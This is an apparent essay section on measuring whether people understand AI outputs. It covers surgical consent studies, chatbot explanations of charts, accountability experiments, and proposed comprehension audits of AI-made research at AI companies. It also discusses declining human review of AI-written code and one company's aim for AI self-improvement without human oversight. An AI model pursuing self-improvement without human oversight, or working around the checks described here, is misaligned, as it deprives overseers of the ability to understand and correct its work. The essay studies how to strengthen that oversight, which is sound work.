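These results are evidence against using simulated patients, such as those in *DischargeBench*, to estimate misreading rates. A language model that reads "a relative reduction of 25%" is unlikely to make the heart-attack reviewer's mistake. A researcher could instruct it to make such mistakes, but she would then be choosing the error rate she wanted to measure. Newer models may imitate people better than GPT-4o did, but finding out would require comparing them with people on the same texts.

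Standard medical exams were no better at predicting how well users would do. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions when fewer than 20% of their users gave the right answer for that scenario.

### Inspecting the text

Another way to avoid testing readers is to examine the output itself. The simplest tools are readability formulas such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the school grade at which someone could read a text:

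grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

"The drug cuts the risk by a quarter" has eight words and nine syllables, which gives it a reading grade of 0.8. By this measure a six-year-old could read the sentence, yet it misleads the reviewer in the heart-attack example. Guidroz and colleagues point out that such formulas count surface features and ignore meaning, and they built their own readability measure instead.

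People can judge what a text means, but they disagree about how others will understand it. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026) had raters judge how a decision-maker would probably interpret 240 model outputs, many about naval decisions such as whether an approaching object is a ship. Agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.23, on the same kind of scale that Lim and colleagues used, and was lowest for how uncertain an output seemed. Pairs of raters who rated at least five of the same outputs agreed much more about uncertainty, so the uneven division of outputs among raters may have lowered the overall figure.

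People interpret words like "probably" differently, which makes it hard to test whether someone has understood them correctly. If the heart-attack report adds that the drug "may cause muscle pain", one reader might take this to mean 1 patient in 100 and another 1 in 5. A tester could ask several competent readers for a number and count someone else's answer as a misreading only if it falls well outside their range. Lim's team cite work by Kim and colleagues (2024) on how phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." affect how much people rely on and trust an answer, but someone can rely less on an answer without having understood how doubtful it is.

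Inspection is still useful for deciding what to test. An editor could search AI reports for relative risk reductions given without the starting risk, or for vague words about probability, and test those sentences on readers first.

The table sets out what the figures from each study can support.

| Study | What was correct | What people were asked | What the figures can support |
|---|---|---|---|
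| Bean and colleagues | At least one suggestion in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, but only 34.0% of all suggestions | Which conditions they considered relevant | At least 47% to 53% of conversations with a relevant condition lost it, for whatever reason. |
| Levy and colleagues | The models' answers to the maths problems | Which earlier sentence a later one depended on | People can barely tell from reasoning text how a model used it. |
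| Lim and colleagues | GPT-5's answers, before the researchers planted errors | Whether a solution contained an error, and where | Readers disputed 7.7% to 20.8% of correct solutions, depending on the format. |
| Shen and Tamkin | The code that the assistant could write on request | Quiz questions about the library | People who had the assistant learned less about the library. |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | Not the point of the question, which concerned the students' own submissions | To recall a line of their code | Students who used AI remembered less of what they submitted. |
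| Guidroz and colleagues | The original passages; an automated check guided the simplification | Multiple-choice questions written from the originals | Simplifying the passages raised scores by 3.9 percentage points. |
| Chan and colleagues | The expert-written summaries; the AI summaries could contain errors | Questions about the health research | People understood more after questioning a chatbot and reading a personal summary. |
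| Nias and colleagues | Not assessed | How a decision-maker would interpret each output | Raters often disagree about how an output will come across. |

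## Whether checking understanding changes it

Counting misreadings in ordinary work requires asking reviewers what they understood, and asking can change their understanding. A reviewer who expects a test may study the report more closely than usual. If she has to say how many of 1,000 patients the heart-attack drug would spare, she may stop to work it out and notice her mistake. A question can also interrupt her at a bad moment and make the rest of her work worse.

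How much this matters depends on the purpose of the check. A surgeon who asks a patient to explain an operation wants the patient to understand it before consenting, so it helps if the question makes the patient think or lets the surgeon correct a mistake. A company that wants to know how often its reviewers misread reports on a normal day has to keep those effects out of its figures. Otherwise, misreadings that the check prevents or corrects will not be counted, and the measured rate will be too low for reports that nobody checks.

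### Consent to surgery and research

*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) describes a randomised trial with 575 patients at seven American veterans' hospitals. Before planned operations, staff used a computer program to take patients through the consent discussion. One group used the standard program, and the other used the same program with an added "repeat back" module, in which patients recounted what they had heard. Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, in *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent*, describe repeat-back as asking patients for the key points in their own words, which makes it closer to teach-back than to a pilot's read-back.

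All the patients then took a test on their own procedure. Those who had repeated the information back scored 71.4% on average, and the others scored 68.2%. The gain was largest for an operation to clear an artery in the neck, where the scores were 73.4% and 67.7%. Consent took 2.6 minutes longer with repeat-back.

An improvement of 3.2 percentage points is modest, about one more right answer in every 30. Some of it may have come from the extra time, since ScienceBlog's *Study finds patients benefit from thorough discussion of recommended operations* (2010) reports that patients who had longer consent discussions understood their operations better. A third group, whose doctors spent the extra 2.6 minutes just talking, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the repeating.

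The trial could detect the effect only because both groups took the same test afterwards. A hospital that recorded what patients said during repeat-back would have had nothing to compare it with. The 68.2% figure is the better measure of how well patients understand ordinary consent discussions.

In another approach, called teach-to-goal, staff keep explaining and asking until the person gets everything right. *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006) describes its use with 204 people aged 50 or over who were considering joining a trial of forms for recording their wishes about future medical care. About 40% of them had limited literacy. The researchers read a simply worded consent form aloud, asked seven questions, explained whatever people had got wrong and went through it again.

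Only 28% of participants answered all seven questions correctly on the first pass, rising to 80% after the second and 98% by the end. The 98% should reassure an ethics committee, which wants participants to understand what they are joining, but the 28% measures how well the form works when people hear it once.

Even the 28% figure can mislead, because it counts only perfect scores. If people had an 83% chance of getting each question right, and their answers were independent, about 28% would get all seven right. So people may understand most of the form even when few get a perfect score on the first pass.

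The final score may overstate how well people understood the form. They heard explanations aimed at the questions they had missed, so some may have learned seven answers without understanding the rest of the form any better. New questions about the same form would have tested this.

Final scores can also rise because people who fail are left out. *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans* uses a similar process and excludes anyone who cannot pass after three attempts, so everyone who joins the study has passed.

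### Correcting a misreading of a chart

In the consent studies, the people being corrected had missed or forgotten something. Xuan and colleagues studied a harder case, in which people had drawn a conclusion that a chart didn't support.

In interviews about credit decisions, the researchers found that showing three explanations side by side did not reliably correct people's mistakes. They then let the nine participants question a chatbot, which answered with a suitable explanation, but the mistakes often persisted. One participant read a chart ranking the features by importance but still thought the features named in a counterfactual explanation must be the important ones. Another asked why the ranking couldn't come from the curves and said they would rather use the curves.

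As before, nobody had told them why their original inference was unsound. The heart-attack reviewer might react the same way to a second table showing 40 heart attacks per 1,000 patients without the drug and 30 with it. She could read both figures correctly and still believe that the drug prevents heart attacks in 25 of every 100 patients, until someone told her that the 25% is a share of the 4% who would have had one without the drug.

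Xuan's team therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that handles each question in four steps:

1. It works out what the user is trying to learn.
2. It checks whether the chart on the screen can answer that, using notes on what each kind of chart is for, how it is made and what it cannot show.
3. If the chart can't answer the question, it explains why.
4. It then shows an explanation that can answer the question, and says why that one is suitable.

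For example, someone looking at the curves might ask which feature mattered most to an applicant's score. The chatbot would explain that each curve comes from varying one feature while holding the others fixed, so the curves can't rank the features. It would then show a feature-importance chart. When the chart on the screen contains the answer, the chatbot gives it directly.

The team tested the system online with 316 people. Each person saw either a feature-importance chart for a single applicant or the curves. Within each type of explanation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first group saw the explanation with a short note about what it conveyed, the second also had a limited chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the last had the full system.

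Everyone practised on two sample applicants, and the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each. The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four of them. For the other six, the right choice was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option on all ten.

| Explanation and questions | Explanation only | Full system |
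|---|---|---|
| **Feature importance**, all ten | 49.3% | 76.0% |
| Four within scope | 67.6% | 80.4% |
| Six out of scope | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| **Curves**, all ten | 40.1% | 72.0% |
| Four within scope | About 76% | About 89% |
| Six out of scope | 16.4% | 60.6% |

The two approximate figures follow from the other scores for the curves and match the 13.4-point gain that Xuan and colleagues report. The feature-importance scores are less consistent. With four questions of one kind and six of the other, the overall scores should be 44.3% and 71.6%, about five points lower than published. The gain is about 27 points with either set of scores.

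The limited chatbot helped less. On feature importance, its users scored 61.5% overall and recognised 49.7% of the out-of-scope questions. On the curves, they scored 49.2% overall and recognised 34.3%. They scored 79.2% on the within-scope questions about feature importance, almost the same as people with the full system, so the fourth step mostly helped people recognise what the original chart could not show. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing a chart that does answer the question makes the limits of the first one clearer.

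The chatbot did not raise scores only by teaching people to choose "cannot tell" more often, because that would have lowered their scores on the within-scope questions, and those rose too. That explanation was plausible because someone who chose "cannot tell" for all ten questions would have scored 60%, more than either group without a chatbot.

The chatbot groups had other advantages. They spent about six minutes longer on the study, and their instructions told them to find out what the explanation could and could not show. Some of the suggested questions closely resembled questions on the test. The chatbot's notes covered mistakes from the earlier interviews, and the test covered many of the same mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn to avoid misreadings that designers already know about, but much weaker evidence that they can learn to avoid unexpected ones.

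The researchers also can't tell how many misreadings the chatbot corrected, because they tested people only at the end. It may have prevented some people from misreading and corrected others who already had. The experiment had no group whose chatbot only gave further explanations, so the evidence against that simpler approach comes from nine interviews.

The chatbot's logs are not a reliable substitute for a test of misreading. Although 77.5% of people's questions went beyond what the explanation could answer, the researchers had asked them to explore its limits. A person can also ask which feature matters most without believing that the chart in front of her shows it.

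### Interruptions and surprise questions

Questions can disturb the work they are meant to measure. Freezing a simulation to ask questions caused no detectable problems in the 11 studies of situation awareness mentioned earlier, and Endsley concludes that freezes are not intrusive.

Eleven studies detected no effect, but they could have missed a small one, as experiments with few participants often do. If each study had a 10% chance of detecting a slight disturbance, all eleven would miss it about 31% of the time. They would be much less likely to miss a large disturbance, so the safest conclusion is that freezes don't usually cause one.

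Freezes are also impractical outside a simulator, since nobody can stop real aircraft to question a controller. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested brain recordings as an alternative that wouldn't interrupt people. The recordings might show that a reviewer was paying attention, but they are unlikely to reveal that she thinks the drug spares 250 patients when it spares 10.

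With written reports, a simpler solution is to wait until the reviewer has made her decision before checking her understanding. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

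The researchers didn't mention that twelve questions about the code would follow, so the students had no reason to study it more carefully than the task required. Those who had used the agent finished the website more accurately but did much worse on the questions. Their scores don't give a misreading rate, because some of the code was wrong and half of the questions asked students to identify what their code contained. Still, a study that measures misreading would benefit from keeping its questions unannounced too.

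A question asked after one task can still affect the next. Balepur's team asked the students questions and then had them extend their websites. Answering the questions may have helped some of them find their way around the code, but there is no way to tell because every student answered questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions designed to make people reason about a language model's answer helped them spot flawed claims.

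A reviewer who has had to work out a benefit per 1,000 patients will probably look for the starting risk in her next report. So only her first check measures how she reads before anyone has questioned her. Later checks can still show whether she has improved.

### Expecting to answer for a decision

People may read differently just because they know that someone could question them. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose oral examinations for the people responsible for AI-made research. They expect the prospect of an audit to encourage researchers to understand their work better, and cite 1996 research on accountability by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues.

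Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which automated systems sometimes failed to report a problem or gave bad advice. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time to identify targets in a combat simulation. Students with the worse aid made more errors, except when the researchers held them accountable.

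*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) studied people who selected job applicants with an AI's help. It found that telling them they were responsible for the decision did not make them check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, but warning them that the system could make errors did.

People may follow an aid's errors even after being warned that it can be wrong. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which students knew that a monitoring aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. When the aid and the instruments conflicted, the students followed the aid an average of 3.9 times out of 6.

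The kind of accountability may explain some of these differences. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms do not improve people's judgement. In his view, people think more critically when they know before deciding that they will have to answer to someone they respect but whose opinion they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. A reviewer who knows that her manager wants the report approved may instead look for reasons to approve it.

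These experiments mostly tested whether people checked automated advice or caught its mistakes. Greater care would help a reviewer who had skimmed past the ten-year period. It might do little for the heart-attack reviewer, who could check the report against the original trial, find "25%" there too, and become even more confident. How much expecting a check reduces misreadings of correct outputs is still unknown, so a company shouldn't assume that a rate measured when reviewers expect a check also applies when they don't.

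### Measuring first and correcting afterwards

A company can measure misreading and still correct it, provided that it does so in that order. For the reports on drug trials, the procedure could be:

1. Choose a random group of reviewers to check and leave the rest unchecked. Don't tell anyone who is in which group.
2. For each reviewer in the checked group, pick one of her decisions at random, whether she approved the report or rejected it.
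3. Once she has recorded that decision, ask her the question and save her first answer.
4. Correct any misreading before she uses the report to advise patients.
5. Later, compare what the two groups do, such as the figures they give in letters to patients.

The first answers give the misreading rate for ordinary work. The letters show whether the check and correction made a difference. If 12% of the unchecked reviewers tell patients that the drug helps one in four, and only 3% of the checked ones do, the company has good evidence that the check and correction reduced this misreading.

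The company has to divide reviewers, rather than reports, into groups, because a reviewer who answers a question on Monday may read Tuesday's report differently. The checks won't stay a surprise for long, since colleagues talk, so the company should finish them quickly and look at whether the people it checked last did better than those it checked first. To learn what announcing the checks would do, it can also announce them to some randomly chosen teams and compare their first answers with everyone else's.

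The number of readings it needs depends on the expected misreading rate, p, and the margin of error it will accept, E. At 95% confidence,

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

For a rate of 12% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the company needs 3.84 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.03², or about 450, readings of correct outputs. If a tenth of the reports contain errors, it needs to sample about 500 reports and determine which are correct.

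The formula also assumes that the question never misclassifies anyone. If the check has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, as in the earlier example, the company would need about 910 readings for the same margin. Even that number assumes the company knows both percentages exactly, and checking more reviewers doesn't reduce the uncertainty in them.

Few companies have hundreds of people reviewing the same kind of report. One with 50 reviewers might be tempted to check each of them nine times. But the answers of any one reviewer tend to resemble each other, and researchers allow for this by dividing the number of readings by

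1 + (readings per reviewer − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between one reviewer's answers. If ρ is 0.2, the 450 readings are worth only about 173 independent ones, and the margin grows from 3 points to almost 5. The later answers would also come from people who had learned what to expect. Checking each reviewer once would avoid both problems, but with 50 people the margin would be about nine points.

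Comparing the letters can take even more people. The company would need about 350 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of wrong letters from 12% to 6%, and more than 1,600 to detect a fall from 12% to 9%. Several companies that use the same kind of report could pool their results, as the seven veterans' hospitals did.

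## Whether approval should depend on demonstrated understanding

A company that questions a sample of its reviewers after they have decided learns how often they misread reports, but the reports go out even when reviewers have misunderstood them. The company could instead hold each report until its reviewer shows that she understands it. In the heart-attack example, the reviewer would have to say how many of 1,000 patients the drug spares from a heart attack before her approval counted. If she answered 250, the company would not release the report.

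The most detailed plan of this kind is for AI companies themselves. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which independent examiners question the people responsible for AI-made research and can halt work that nobody can explain. The proposal cites statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

### An oral examination

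The auditors examine a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of separate code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much the AI did.

Auditors pick some contributions at random and others because they are important or seem to have had little human attention. They study the code, results and records without telling the team. They announce the audit once they have their questions, and the meeting must follow too soon for anyone to learn the material first. Bodkin and colleagues don't say how many days can pass between the announcement and the meeting.

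The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors ask open questions, repeat the answers back to check their own understanding, and follow up on anything doubtful. Contributors must say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit is about what they understood at the time.

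How much they need to know depends on the subject.

| Depth of understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Thorough | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team worked and made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model, and why it behaves as it does |

The last row is there because nobody can fully explain how a large model works.

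A team passes, passes conditionally or fails. A conditional pass means that the team has a gap in its understanding of some less important part and a deadline for closing it. A team with even one critical gap fails. The company must then pause the release of everything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The company may not discipline anyone for failing.

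The paper includes a fictional audit, drafted by Anthropic's Claude Fable and edited by the authors. A team has built software, mostly with AI, that runs many experiments and passes the best-scoring model to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. When asked what happens to a run that stops early, he says the software leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could come first. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit. The software had passed all its automatic tests, and someone had reviewed every change.

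The auditors would presumably have failed the team even if filling in the scores had been a sensible design, because nobody knew the code did it. In a second fictional case, an engineer analyses an odd result badly but can explain what he did and why, and his team passes. The grade therefore depends on whether people understand the work rather than whether the work is right, as a measure of misreading should.

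However, the audit tests the team as a whole. For most subjects, it is enough if one contributor can answer each question. That is reasonable for work too large for one person to master, but the contributor who understands the code may not be the one who approved it. The rules are also somewhat unclear about what happens when a colleague corrects someone's wrong answer, since a seriously wrong answer is grounds for failure under the detailed marking guide.

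### How many audits are enough

Auditors can't examine everything. Suppose that a share f of all contributions would fail. A single randomly chosen audit finds no failure with probability 1 − f, and n independent audits all find none with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a probability d of finding at least one failure, the auditors need

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = d

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

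If 25% of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding one, n is ln 0.01 / ln 0.75, or 16.01, which they have to round up to 17. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers:

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

One failure in 17 audits shows that there is a problem, but 17 audits are too few to estimate its size precisely. Seventeen passes would not rule out a problem either, because a company where 16% of contributions would fail still has about a 5% chance of passing all 17.

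The table also assumes that auditors always recognise a team that doesn't understand its work. If they recognise only half of such teams, it takes 35 audits instead of 17. Wrongly failing teams that do understand could be worse. If auditors fail 5% of those teams, then 17 audits at a company where every team understands its work have a 58% chance of producing at least one failure, and so a needless halt.

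### No pilot so far

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have reported a trial of comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits whose results would not bind the company. They expect the pilot to take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit.

The pilot succeeds only if two auditors who grade separately agree on at least 90% of their ratings. This threshold is too easy to meet if most teams do well, because two auditors who each passed 95% of them at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A kappa, as used in marking teach-back, would be more informative because it corrects for chance agreement. The researchers also acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood everything or the auditors missed everything. Adding a few engineers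 who had never seen the code, without telling the auditors, would help distinguish the two, since the auditors should fail them.

AI companies have begun to let in outside examiners for other purposes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. One of them, the research organisation Transluce, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. These assessors can talk to OpenAI's researchers to learn about the models, but not to test the researchers' understanding.

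The terms would also restrict what a comprehension audit could publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, another of the four. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A comprehension audit consists largely of talking to employees, so under the same terms OpenAI could prevent auditors from publishing most of an unfavourable finding, although they could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

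### Fewer comments on each line of code

Bodkin and colleagues think audits are urgent because people are reading AI-written code less closely. As evidence, they counted the comments that human reviewers attached to lines of code in 2,135 public projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They compared January to March 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026.

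In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The second group must include some AI-written code, because many tools leave no trace.

The fall in comments per line is weak evidence about understanding, because much of it could reflect growth in the amount of code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as many lines in the spring of 2026 as in early 2024. If code grew that much everywhere and reviewers wrote as many comments as before, comments per line would fall to 35% of the earlier rate. Each line would get less attention even though reviewers were working as hard as before. The line counts also include software-generated files, which people seldom comment on.

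The share of changes that another person reviewed stayed at about 80% for code without signs of AI. It was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors.

The figures are more worrying for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but under 30% by 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the 2026 figure was about 40%. Nobody other than the submitter can have understood a change that no one else looked at. When someone did look, the number of comments doesn't show how they interpreted the code. Bodkin and colleagues use such figures only to decide where to audit.

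### A minimum level of understanding

Programming used to have a built-in test of understanding. Spinellis (2026) points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a programmer who didn't understand a program would fail when she tried to change it. When AI writes the change and it passes the automated tests, she can approve it while wrongly believing she understands it, and no objective mechanism will reveal her mistake. The old test was imperfect, since programmers copied code they half understood long before AI, but it stopped many people who didn't understand the code.

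Lin and colleagues want institutions to set an explicit minimum standard for overseers, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. An overseer must be able to find faults in a plausible-sounding output, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and refer the matter to someone else. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being bad at another. Someone who can't explain without help why the system reached its result should not approve it.

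Institutions would occasionally test reviewers' understanding with the AI switched off. Programmers might have to diagnose a planted bug, and doctors might review patient charts containing deliberate errors.

Lin's team give no pass mark and leave each profession to decide what its overseers must understand. That is sensible, but it means no one can yet apply the threshold as a standard. The threshold also concerns a person's general ability, so testing it can't replace checking whether they understood a particular report.

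### Drug labels and reactor operators

In some fields, permission already depends on tested understanding. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a drug without a prescription may have to show that ordinary people understand the label. Researchers give the label to potential buyers, ask them about its most important instructions, and compare their answers with a pass mark set in advance.

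Suppose the company has to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of people understand who should not take the drug. If 460 of 500 people answer correctly, the result is 92%, but the lower end of the confidence interval is just below 90%, so the label fails. The company then rewrites the label and tests it again, but nobody tests whether the customers who later buy the drug understand it.

An AI company could test its drug reports this way before any hospital used them. The company would have to change any sentence that led many doctors to answer 250. But a model writes a new report each time, whereas a label stays the same. A format that works for one drug may mislead readers when the starting risk is much lower or the model words the result differently, so the company would have to keep testing samples of new reports.

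Nuclear power stations test the person instead. American reactor operators must pass a written examination and a practical test to get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Bodkin and colleagues cite this as a precedent but point out that engineers understand the theory behind a reactor much better than anyone understands a large AI model, so examiners have more settled knowledge to test.

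A licence shows that an operator is able to interpret her instruments, but she can still misread them on a given day. The captain at Haneda was a qualified pilot and still misunderstood the tower. Licensing reviewers would keep out people who don't know what a relative risk is, but it would do less to prevent mistakes by those who do know and misread a particular sentence.

### What European law will require

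Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not require anyone to demonstrate understanding. According to the official text published by the European Commission, suppliers must provide a high-risk system in a way that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do several things, including "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output". The text mentions the available interpretation tools and methods as a factor to take into account.

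A supplier could therefore argue that it had met this requirement by providing clear reports and good instructions, even if some overseers misread them. The article doesn't specify what share of overseers must interpret the output correctly or how to measure that share. Langer and colleagues note a similar gap in its requirement that overseers understand a system's limitations, since nobody has clearly defined how much understanding is enough.

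The article makes action depend on human confirmation in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. The organisation using the system may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

A second reviewer is a good defence against slips. If two reviewers each independently misread 12% of reports, both will misread the same report only 1.4% of the time. But a badly worded sentence will tend to mislead both in the same way, and then the second signature increases confidence in the approval without making a shared misreading much less likely.

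These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them in July 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the delay covers the sections on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. The article will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

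### When a machine can check the work

Suppose a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. Proof-checking software such as Lean can verify every step. A person who read the proof would add almost nothing to that certainty, and she might wrongly reject it, as some readers did with GPT-5's correct solutions. Making the company wait until she understood the proof would delay it without improving accuracy. As models improve, such a rule would also limit research to what people can follow.

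This is a good argument against making people check proofs, but somebody still has to understand what the software has proved. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. A person has to notice that the specification should also have required the output to contain the original items.

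Even when the specification is right, people can misread it. Software can verify that a fall from 4% to 3% is a relative reduction of 25%, but the heart-attack reviewer will still misunderstand the figure in the same way. Similarly, a proof might show that a program never deletes a file while another program has it open. An engineer might think this means that it never deletes a file anyone needs, and run it on a folder that has no backup. A proof lets a company ask reviewers only about the conclusion, not the reasoning, which makes testing much less work but doesn't remove the need for it.

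Supporters of machine checking can reply that nobody needs to understand a result that only other software will use. They are right as long as no person relies on the result later, for instance when deciding whether to release the whole system.

Most AI research is also experimental, and no proof can establish that an experiment measures what researchers intended. People would have to rely on another AI's review instead. Bodkin and colleagues consider this inadequate until developers can make a strong case that it is safe. They note that Recursive, a company that wants AI to improve itself without human oversight, acknowledges that doing so safely is an open research problem.

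### Cost and rehearsal

The audits would not cost an AI laboratory much, since 17 audits a quarter at 45 hours each would keep about one and a half auditors busy. A halt could cost far more, particularly if a rival kept working. Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to pressure laboratories to weaken the audits, and auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer all laboratories to face the same legal requirement and not choose their own auditors.

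An ordinary reviewer who approves 100 reports a day and takes 30 seconds to answer one question about each would spend 50 minutes a day on these questions. To save time, a company could limit the questions to reports that people will act on and whose consequences are hard to undo.

People can also prepare for a test without having understood the work when they approved it. An engineer could have a model explain the code to her the night before an audit and learn the likely answers. Short notice makes this harder, and so do follow-up questions, which exposed the fictional team leader. A ban on AI during the meeting needs someone to enforce it, since some of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI on a quiz despite a warning.

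Auditors will still struggle to tell whether a reviewer understood the code when she approved it or studied it just before the audit. They may also fail someone who understood the code when she approved it but has since forgotten the details. Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors consult records from the time of approval, but a model may have written those too.

Cramming has some value, because a team that studies its code for fear of an audit will know it better when it makes the next change. Cramming is more harmful when the questions are short and repeated. A reviewer who has to enter the benefit per 1,000 patients every day will learn to subtract one percentage from the other and multiply by ten. She will get 10 for the heart-attack drug and may still tell her patients that it helps one in four. Lin and colleagues predict that people will give such formulaic answers when employers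 reward speed, and recommend asking questions only occasionally and making them specific to the case.

### Who should bear the duty

A reviewer doesn't choose how the model words its reports or how many she must approve in a day. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026), Passi and Singh argue that companies treat the users of AI agents as a safety mechanism without giving them the means to do that job. Their research includes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests such agents. They observe that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done, and that she may then take the blame for failures she couldn't prevent.

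One view is that making a reviewer pass a test before she can approve a report puts the burden on the wrong person. Instead, it holds, the companies that build agents should make it easier to connect a result with the work behind it, and the organisations that use agents should assign oversight only to people with enough time, training, authority and expertise. Drug labels support this view, since rewording them removed most of the patients' errors, and testing the patients would not have made the labels clearer.

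Lin and colleagues partly agree. They say people should be responsible only for what they can verify and change. If a job makes adequate understanding impossible, the organisation should redesign the system, narrow the reviewer's role or give the responsibility to someone else.

A builder can't tell whether a clearer report works without testing it on some readers, and better design won't prevent every misreading. People who had practised with Xuan and colleagues' chatbot still misread some of the credit charts. When a doctor passes on a misreading, it doesn't help the patient that the report's designer was at fault.

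Reviewers can be tested without being blamed for wrong answers. Bodkin and colleagues make an executive responsible for fixing a failure and protect the staff who answered the questions, though a team that has delayed a release will probably feel blamed anyway. A hospital could do something similar with the drug report. A wrong answer would block the approval until someone had explained the figure to the reviewer, and the hospital would record the wrong answer as a fault in the report. Once several reviewers had entered 250, the company that built the system would have to rewrite the sentence.
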